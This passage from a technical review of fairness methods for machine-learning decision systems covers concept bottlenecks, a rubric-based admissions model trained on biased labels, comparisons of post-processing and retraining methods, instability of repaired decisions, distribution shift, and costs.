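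Deleting suspicious criteria may not help. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise 200 activities, such as frying, in photos of people. Most of their criteria were objects or places, such as "a stove". The last column of the table shows how much more the model's answers reveal about a person's gender than equally accurate answers with random mistakes would.

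| Model | Accuracy | Added gender information, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 44.10% | 8.68 |
| Ordinary network with an adversary | 42.83% | 7.21 |
| Bottleneck | 41.51% | 8.19 |
| Bottleneck using only the highest scores for each photo | 43.35% | 7.84 |
| The same, with an adversary | 42.69% | 6.29 |

The plain bottleneck barely reduced the model's bias. Tong and colleagues then removed the most gendered criteria, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", and retrained the model, but its bias did not fall. They suspect that it learned to get the same information from other criteria. Setting the scores for about 50 such gendered criteria to zero without retraining reduced the bias by at most half a point.

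*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real lists of criteria are nearly always incomplete, and a strict bottleneck then loses accuracy. The paper accepts that hidden shortcuts can make a model unfair but sets this concern aside because it applies to neural networks in general, which an operator trying to remove a known bias can't do.

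### An admissions model with biased labels

Isley and colleagues tested whether named criteria can protect a model from label bias. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which included CVs, transcripts, letters of recommendation and essays. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. Isley and colleagues treated these scores as the applicants' true quality, then added a bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's by a random amount that averaged b. They varied b from 0 to 2.5 points, so the average gap between equally good men and women reached 5 points.

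They first turned each application into about 1,000 numbers, mostly with a general-purpose text tool, and trained a linear model on these numbers to predict the biased scores. An imaginary programme then admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions. As b rose to 2.5, the proportion of women admitted fell almost to zero, and the average true score of the admitted class also fell.

The model inherited the bias because its inputs revealed gender. Let Y be the true score, B the amount the bias adds, and π the probability, given the representation R, that the applicant is a man. The best prediction of the biased score is

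E[Y + B | R] = E[Y | R] + E[B | R].

B averages b for men and -b for women and otherwise has nothing to do with the application. Its expected value is therefore

E[B | R] = π × b + (1 - π) × (-b) = b(2π - 1).

Suppose b is 1 and the representation of an application suggests a 95% chance that the applicant is a man. The model adds 0.90 points. If rewriting the application as a woman's lowers that chance to 4%, the model subtracts 0.92 points instead, so the rewriting costs the applicant 1.82 points. Averaged over all applicants,

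audit bias = audit bias with true labels + 2b × average change in π.

The model originally favoured women by 0.64 points, and the average change was 0.91. From these values, the formula predicts a bias towards men of 1.18 points when b is 1 and 3.91 points when b is 2.5. The measured bias broadly followed these predictions.

With a different text tool, the average change was only 0.67, so the model inherited less of the bias, even though gender could still be predicted with an AUC of 98.2%. A high AUC alone therefore doesn't show how much bias a model will inherit.

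### Three ways to take gender out

Orthogonalisation removes the correlation between gender and each number in the representation. Like other forms of erasure, it pushes decisions towards demographic parity, which disadvantages the group with the stronger applicants. The orthogonalised models admitted a class with lower true scores than the rubric described below did, and they still showed moderate audit bias. A number can be uncorrelated with gender across all applicants and still change when someone rewrites the pronouns in one application.

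Redaction replaced names and other signs of gender with neutral wording. Like the name filter, it guarantees zero audit bias. But a model could still predict gender from the redacted applications with an AUC of 81.3%, down from 99.6%, so the model could still learn the biased labels. Suppose the remaining clues suggest a 70% chance that one applicant is a man and a 30% chance that another is. When b is 2.5, the model adds 1 point for the first and subtracts 1 for the second. The audit misses this 2-point gap because it doesn't change the remaining clues.

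Averaging the scores of the male and female versions, also called *marginalisation*, guarantees zero audit bias too. It calculates

new score = w × h(T(X,m)) + (1 - w) × h(T(X,f)),

where w is a fixed weight between 0 and 1.

Averaging can still harm women. If an application would score 12.00 as a man's and 12.64 as a woman's, equal weights give it 12.32 either way, so a woman loses 0.32 points and a man gains as many. This would be fair if the 0.64-point difference came from prejudice, but the officers' own scores suggest it didn't. Among applicants with similar qualifications on the rubric, men scored 0.17 points higher than women, with a 95% interval from -0.07 to 0.41. This is consistent with the text tool having missed relevant qualifications. Averaging generally did better than orthogonalisation and redaction, but not as well as the rubric.

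### The rubric

Isley and colleagues built their rubric, a list of criteria for judging applications, with the admissions officers:

1. They used the officers' scoring guide to list the information the officers considered and the documents that contained it.
2. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, extract each item from every application in a fixed format.
3. They trained preliminary models on the results. Where a model's score differed sharply from the officers', they looked for relevant information the list had missed, then repeated the process.

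The final rubric had 396 items. Of these, 335 came from transcripts, including grades in particular subjects, and 39 came from letters of recommendation, such as the strength of the endorsement. The other 22 came from essays and CVs. A linear model then learned weights for these items and for some structured data, such as test scores.

This works like a concept bottleneck, with GPT-5-mini as g and the linear model as f. GPT-5-mini was not trained on the biased admissions scores, so it couldn't learn from them to encode gender in its ratings. The rubric ratings still predicted gender, but only with an AUC of 61.7%. Even perfect ratings could reveal something about gender, for example because men and women may choose different subjects.

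At every level of b, the rubric model had almost no audit bias, and it admitted the class with the highest average true score and the most even balance of men and women. When Isley and colleagues gave a model both the rubric and the text representation, the bias returned, so the protection came from leaving out the rest of the text.

### Fitting the labels worse and the truth better

Leaving out information usually makes predictions worse, but it can make them better when the labels are biased. Suppose a man and a woman have identical rubric items and both deserve a 14. With b at 1, their labels are 15 and 13. A model that can infer gender predicts 15 and 13, which matches the labels but is a point off what each person deserves. A model that is given only the rubric items predicts the correct score of 14 for both, even though this doesn't match either label.

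Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general version. Compare a model that uses only the chosen criteria with a fuller one that also uses other information, both trained to make the best possible predictions of the labels. The fuller model's extra squared error on the true outcome is

reduction in squared error on the labels - 2 × C,

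where C is the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true outcome among people who are identical on the chosen criteria. If the other information says nothing more about true quality, C is zero, and whatever the fuller model gains on the labels it loses on the truth. In the example above, its squared error falls by 1 on the labels and rises by 1 on the truth.

Isley and colleagues believe this roughly describes their data, because officers scored applicants almost entirely on information in the rubric. Models that used the text representation predicted the biased labels more accurately, but the rubric model predicted the true scores best.

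Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a similar effect in healthcare, where programmes for high-risk patients often use future medical costs as a stand-in for need. They trained two models to predict costs. The one that left out demographics and past spending identified more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

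If the labels differ from the truth only by random noise, though, extra information generally helps. An employer with only biased labels can't measure which model is closer to the truth, so it has to rely on experts' judgement that the list of criteria includes nearly everything relevant. When Isley and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the rubric model's inputs, audit bias stayed near zero even with a tenth of the inputs, but the quality of the admitted class fell as they removed more.

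### When the bias rewards a criterion on the list

A rubric can't stop a model from giving a legitimate criterion the wrong weight, because the model still learns the weights from the labels. If women do more public service and the labels are biased against women, the model may learn to undervalue public service. It then underrates a woman who has done a lot of it, but it also underrates a man with the same record, so the audit doesn't detect the bias.

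Isley and colleagues simulated this problem by raising the scores of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowering everyone else's. The rubric model again had almost no audit bias and admitted more women than the text model. However, as the advantage grew, the true quality of its admitted class fell, eventually below that of the text model's class. The rubric lists applicants' subjects, so the model could learn the unfair advantage directly.

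An operator should inspect the learned weights and question any that seem unjustified. This is possible because each weight belongs to a named rubric item, but the method doesn't show what the right weight would be. It also doesn't enforce equal selection rates or equalized odds, so the employer has to measure any gaps between groups separately.

### What the evidence leaves open

The main comparison gave the rubric an advantage because Isley and colleagues treated the officers' scores as the true measure of quality and built the rubric from the officers' scoring guide. A model that captures the guide will predict those scores well, whether or not the officers are good judges.

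Isley and colleagues also ran a test using students' first-year grades in core quantitative courses instead of the officers' scores. After they biased those grades in favour of men, the rubric model still selected students with higher actual grades than the text model did, and the share of women changed less. The rubric's advantage therefore does not come only from using the officers' scores. When they biased admissions scores by race instead of gender, the rubric again kept the make-up of the class more stable. They did not measure audit bias in either test.

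These results all come from one programme and from biases the researchers added, which may be simpler than real prejudice. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues found a similar benefit when training language models (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026). They turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 separately scored items, used 89 of them, and rewarded answers by a weighted sum. When the preference labels were biased by gender, ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the rubric passed on much less of it. The team includes all three researchers from the admissions study, so this is not an independent replication.

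The language model that scores the criteria can also introduce bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that adding gendered names to résumés changed some language models' ratings. One model gave higher ratings only to female names. In the admissions study, most rubric scores barely changed between male and female versions of an application, but some shifted detectably, and the researchers did not repeat the scoring with another language model. An employer could remove names before scoring and audit each criterion as well as the final decision. Neither step would correct bias in the evidence, such as recommenders praising men more warmly than equally good women.

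Employers can use this method with a rented language model, because they need its ratings of the criteria but not its weights. They also don't need applicants' group membership to train the final model or make decisions, only to check the results. But they need past applications with scores and a lot of time from people who know what the job requires. Isley and colleagues think that only part of this work can be automated, and that automating it might cut short useful discussion about what should count.

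A rubric that excludes group membership does so even where it is relevant. Group membership can help predict a patient's risk, and an institution may want to consider it to correct a historical disadvantage, where the law allows.

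## What direct comparisons of the methods show

*BiMi Sheets* points out that researchers often compare a new method only with a small set of methods from 2016 to 2019. Studies that test several kinds of method on the same data are more useful for choosing one, but two of these studies seem to contradict each other.

### Changed weights against group thresholds

Savani and colleagues compared three post-processing methods with four methods that change a trained network's weights. They tested them on three sets of personal records and a collection of celebrity photos. On the records, they gave every method about 30 minutes. The methods that changed weights did significantly better, sometimes even on the criterion a post-processing method was designed for.

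However, the test favoured the weight searches because it judged every method by the score they maximise, which is 0 for any model with a bias of 0.05 or more. Each post-processing method was designed to meet its own fixed criterion instead. In the hiring example, the equalized-odds lottery leaves a gap in selection rates of about 9 percentage points, or 0.09. If the test measured bias by that gap, the lottery would score 0 despite fully meeting its own criterion. Savani and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but reply that some of their methods had both higher scores and less bias.

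Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reached the opposite conclusion after training 11,000 models. Their main data were five sets of US census records, each covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people, with tasks such as predicting income or health insurance. The protected attribute was race, divided into four groups. For each dataset they trained 1,000 models, some without any fairness method, some on altered data and some under a fairness constraint, including the reductions method. They then took the most accurate model and gave each racial group its own threshold. At every limit on the equalized-odds gap, this model was at least as accurate as the other 999, within the margin of error.

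Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons had two flaws. One was that they compared models with different remaining gaps. Post-processing usually closes the gap completely, while retraining leaves some of it, so the retrained model can look more accurate just because it has closed less of the gap. They therefore wrote a linear programme that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

The other mistake was comparing methods built on different base models. A retrained model may produce better scores for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as a longer training run. To check for this, Cruz and Hardt use *unprocessing*, in which they take the retrained model and choose a new threshold for each group to make the model as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness.

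Suppose the hiring model has 79% accuracy and a 20-point gap in error rates, and retraining it gives 77% accuracy and a 3-point gap. Neither version is better on both counts. If unprocessing brings the retrained model to 78% accuracy and an 18-point gap, the original is the more accurate of the two unconstrained models, and Cruz and Hardt would expect it to remain more accurate than the retrained model after thresholds reduce its gap to 3 points. If unprocessing instead brings the retrained model to 81% accuracy, retraining has produced better scores, and the operator should set thresholds on those. The second outcome occurred on three of the five census datasets, where the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method.

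The two studies tested different things, so their results don't really conflict. The equalized-odds method that Savani and colleagues used flips a model's yes/no answers, whereas Cruz and Hardt set thresholds on scores. In the hiring example, that alone can make the difference between 73.4% and 80% accuracy. Savani and colleagues also gave their networks extra training on the task, which may have improved the scores. They didn't try unprocessing, which would have shown how much of their advantage came from better scores.

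Cruz and Hardt did not test weight editing, photos or text. Their most accurate models were always built from decision trees, not neural networks. Thresholds need a score close to the best possible prediction, which is easier to achieve with a million rows of census data than with 2,000 job applications. Cruz and Hardt also chose the best of 1,000 models, while an employer that rents its software has only one to correct. Knowing that thresholds would have been best is little help to an employer that can't legally use applicants' groups when making decisions.

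### Chest X-rays and hospital records

Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022), in *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, ran a similar comparison on both images and tables. They added two methods of their own for a network that is already trained:

- Gap fine-tuning trains the network briefly with only one aim, to shrink the difference between the groups' average scores.
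- Pruning calculates how strongly each neuron affects that difference, then removes the most influential neurons in steps.

Both methods keep the least biased version whose balanced accuracy stays above a chosen minimum. The table shows results for one type of image network, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. The first task was to detect an enlarged space between the lungs, with sex as the protected attribute. The second was to detect pneumonia, with a comparison between White patients and Hispanic or Latino patients.

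| Method | Sex: gap in true positive rates, points | Sex: balanced accuracy | Ethnicity: gap in true positive rates, points | Ethnicity: balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 77% | 14 | 73% |
| Gap fine-tuning | 1 | 76% | 8 | 71% |
| Pruning | 0 | 76% | 9 | 71% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 4 | 73% | 13 | 70% |
| Reject-option post-processing | 5 | 75% | 7 | 65% |
| Equalized-odds lottery | 1 | 75% | 0 | 70% |

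The two new methods did as well as the lottery for sex, but only the lottery closed the gap for ethnicity. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that X-rays reveal ethnicity less clearly than sex, and they had only about 1,000 images for the repair. The lottery is given the patient's ethnicity, so it doesn't need to detect it in the image.

The gap in the last row averages zero because it favoured different groups in different splits. Its standard deviation across splits was 6 points, so a hospital that fits the lottery once should still expect a gap of several points.

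The ranking reversed on intensive-care records, where the task was to predict deaths in hospital and the protected attribute was type of health insurance. Gap fine-tuning closed a 5-point gap in true positive rates and kept balanced accuracy at 75%. The lottery also closed the gap, but balanced accuracy fell to 57%, not much better than guessing.

### Language models against conventional methods

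Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, asked whether an employer with ordinary tables of data would do better with a language model. They compared eight conventional methods with eight ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini. The conventional methods included cleaning the training data, adversarial training and post-processing, each applied to four kinds of model. Each prompt described a person in words and gave 16 solved examples, chosen in various ways to encourage fair answers. The six tasks came from the Adult income data, the COMPAS reoffending data and a set of credit card records.

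On average, the conventional methods left a 48.3% smaller gap in selection rates and a 59.6% smaller gap in true positive rates. Their accuracy was also 11.1% higher in relative terms. They were significantly better in 13 of 18 comparisons of fairness and 20 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and three other more capable models on the Adult data and reached the same conclusion, though developers have released stronger models since.

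These averages mix the quality of the remedy with the quality of the base model, which is the second mistake that Cruz and Hardt describe. On COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, the gap in true positive rates before any remedy was 77.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 23.6 points for the conventional models. The prompts cut GPT-4o-mini's gap by 37% on average, while the conventional models' gap fell by 60% with conventional methods. The conventional remedies still worked better, but much of the final difference existed before any remedy was applied. On the credit data with sex as the protected attribute, the conventional models started with a gap of only 1.1 points, so they had hardly any bias to remove.

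Earlier studies reported better results for similar prompts. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to artificial test sets with equal numbers of people in every combination of group and label. When they switched from such a test set to people picked at random from the Adult data, the average gap in selection rates rose by 138.4%. In the hiring example, a test set with equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants in both groups would also make the gap look smaller. The model would select 50% of A and 35% of B, so the measured gap would be 15 points instead of 26.

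The gap in true positive rates also rose, by 49.7%, although changing the mix of labels shouldn't systematically affect it. The gap fell slightly for sex, from 8.6 to 8.0 points, but rose for race, from 7.6 to 16.2. A likely reason is chance, which can produce large gaps when groups are small. The balanced test set contained 128 high earners from each racial group, but a random sample of the same size would contain only about a dozen who weren't White.

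Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models on all the training data instead of prompting them with 16 examples. Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting and brought the models roughly level with the conventional methods. The fine-tuned models were significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance and in none of the 18 comparisons of fairness.

These results don't show how to handle whole written applications, which conventional models can't read without first turning them into numbers. The comparisons for text are narrower, because the résumé and admissions studies each tested only a few remedies against one another, and none tested all three of name filters, activation editing and named criteria.

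### How the criterion and the data change the order

In Li and colleagues' results for the Adult data, how the methods compare depends heavily on the chosen criterion. The protected attribute is sex, and one method, correlation tuning, adjusts the training data to weaken the link between sex and income.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates, points | Gap in true positive rates, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
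| None | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| Correlation tuning | 84.5% | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial training | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 |
| Equalized-odds lottery | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| Reject-option post-processing | 77.6% | 3.6 | 15.7 |

An operator who wants demographic parity would probably choose adversarial training, which lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. But adversarial training is the worst choice in the table for equal opportunity, because it more than doubles the equal opportunity gap. Correlation tuning is the best choice for equal opportunity but leaves most of the gap in selection rates.

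A method that does well on one dataset can also fail on another. On the COMPAS data with sex as the protected attribute, adversarial training widened both gaps, the first from 28.4 to 34.8 points and the second from 22.1 to 26.9. Reject-option post-processing, which had lowered accuracy by seven points on Adult, reduced the gaps to 5.7 and 4.2 points without lowering accuracy.

The same method can give very different results on the same dataset in different studies. With race as the protected attribute on COMPAS, Li and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 64.1% after reject-option post-processing, while Marcinkevičs and colleagues measured 50%, the score of a model that accepts everyone. The second study used a different base model and a different version of the data, with 7,214 people instead of 6,172, and it is unclear which difference mattered. An operator should therefore treat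 a published ranking as a list of candidates to try on its own data, giving each the same tuning time and several random starts.

The comparison also depends on how an employer uses the scores. *Reranking individuals* (2024) distinguishes methods that change people's scores from methods that change only the final yes or no, and argues that comparing the yes/no answers makes little sense without knowing how decisions will be made. For example, an employer that always interviews the 100 highest-scoring applicants needs a corrected ranking, so a method that changes only the yes or no would not help.

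### Similar scores, different people

Two repairs with the same accuracy and fairness can still change decisions for different people. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on each of five datasets and repaired it in several ways, tuning the methods to reach similar accuracy and fairness where possible. In every dataset, less than 9% of the people whose decisions were changed by at least one method had them changed by all of the methods.

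Part of this disagreement comes from how many decisions each method changes. On the credit data, reject-option post-processing changed 0.4% of decisions and the reductions method changed 18.4%, so the two sets of changed decisions could overlap by at most about 2%. On the Adult dataset, the methods changed more similar numbers of decisions, but the overlap was still below 9%.

The next table covers the methods that target demographic parity. The learned fair representations method re-encodes the data before training to hide the protected attribute.

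| Method | Decisions changed on Adult, average of ten runs | Changed in all ten runs | Average on each of the five datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% | 1% to 18% |
| Reject-option post-processing | 11.2% | 11.2% | 0.4% to 48% |
| Adversarial training | 11.6% | 4.2% | 7% to 21% |
| Learned fair representations | 11.7% | 2.4% | 7% to 26% |
| Reductions method | 18.9% | 0.1% | 9% to 31% |

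Someone rejected after one run of adversarial training might have been accepted after another. The reductions method was the least stable on Adult, probably in part because it picks a classifier at random for each person, but on COMPAS almost all of its changes were the same in every run. Post-processing was usually more stable and changed fewer decisions, since it starts from the existing model's outputs. But on a set of Dutch census records, the reject option, a post-processing method, changed nearly half of all decisions.

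Some of the changes did nothing to close the gap. On Adult, where women had the lower selection rate, more than 37% of the changes made by the reductions method either accepted a man or rejected a woman. Krco and colleagues think some of these may be by-products of keeping the model accurate.

The share of people accepted also differed between the repaired models. On the Adult dataset, the model trained on learned fair representations gave about 17% of people the favourable outcome, while reject-option post-processing gave it to only about 9%. An employer with a fixed number of interviews couldn't simply swap one for the other. Krco and colleagues recommend that anyone choosing a method first check how many decisions change, in which direction, how the acceptance rate moves, who is affected, and whether any subgroup still faces a large gap.

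### When the applicants change

A repair can also stop working when an organisation uses the model in a new place. Suppose an employer achieves demographic parity by selecting 56% of applicants from each of two groups, A and B. It accepts 80% of A's qualified applicants and 20% of its unqualified ones, and 90% of B's qualified applicants and a third of its unqualified ones. It then opens a second office, where 60% of B's applicants are qualified instead of 40%. With the same error rates, the model would select 67% of B but still 56% of A, a gap of 11 points in B's favour.

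Equalized odds would still hold after this change, because it compares people with the same label. It would fail if the scores became less accurate for one group, for example because group B's applicants at the new office had attended schools that were not in the model's training data.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology models on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere, including six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. Corrections that closed fairness gaps on the original data did not reliably close them on the new data.

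One response is to repair the model separately at each site. Marcinkevičs and colleagues designed their methods for cases where one hospital trains a network and others adapt it to their own patients. Each site then needs its own sample of people whose outcomes and group membership are known. The pneumonia results show that a thousand people may not be enough.

### What the remedies cost

The studies measured computing requirements on different data and hardware, so the figures below are only roughly comparable. The last two rows are for language models, and the final row covers the module that equalises how strongly a model associates different groups with stereotypes.

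| Remedy | Computing needed to fit it | Whose group the operator must know | Added delay per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group thresholds | Seconds, once the sample has scores | The fitting sample and every new applicant | Almost none |
| Reductions method | 10 to 100 times ordinary training | Everyone in the training data | Almost none |
| Changing a small network's weights | About 30 minutes | The fitting sample | None |
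| Fine-tuning a language model on cleaned data | 1.1 hours and $8.32 | Everyone in the training data | Not measured |
| Module inside a language model | About 2 minutes | Nobody | 0.1 seconds |

The first two rows come from Cruz and Hardt, whose full experiment took 20,526 hours of processor time. The median model took about 10 minutes, but the mean was 112 minutes because a few fairness methods were much slower. For one hiring model with 2,000 past applicants, the cost of computing is unlikely to determine which method to use. Collecting reliable records of outcomes and group membership will usually cost far more.

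Operators also need to know what a method can do before they try it, and this is harder to find out than it should be. *BiMi Sheets* proposes a standard sheet describing how a method works, which models and data it fits, which fairness definition it uses, what the software requires and where people have tested it. The sheet also records whether the method guarantees a fairness limit, lets the user adjust the strength of the correction without a guarantee, or offers neither.

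Existing documentation often leaves these things out. The paper checks 20 entries in five fairness toolkits. For 13 entries, the documentation doesn't make clear whether the method can handle more than two groups, and for five entries it gives no information about guarantees. The proposed sheet has no separate entry for computing time, delay or the number of decisions a method changes, so an employer should also ask a vendor for those.
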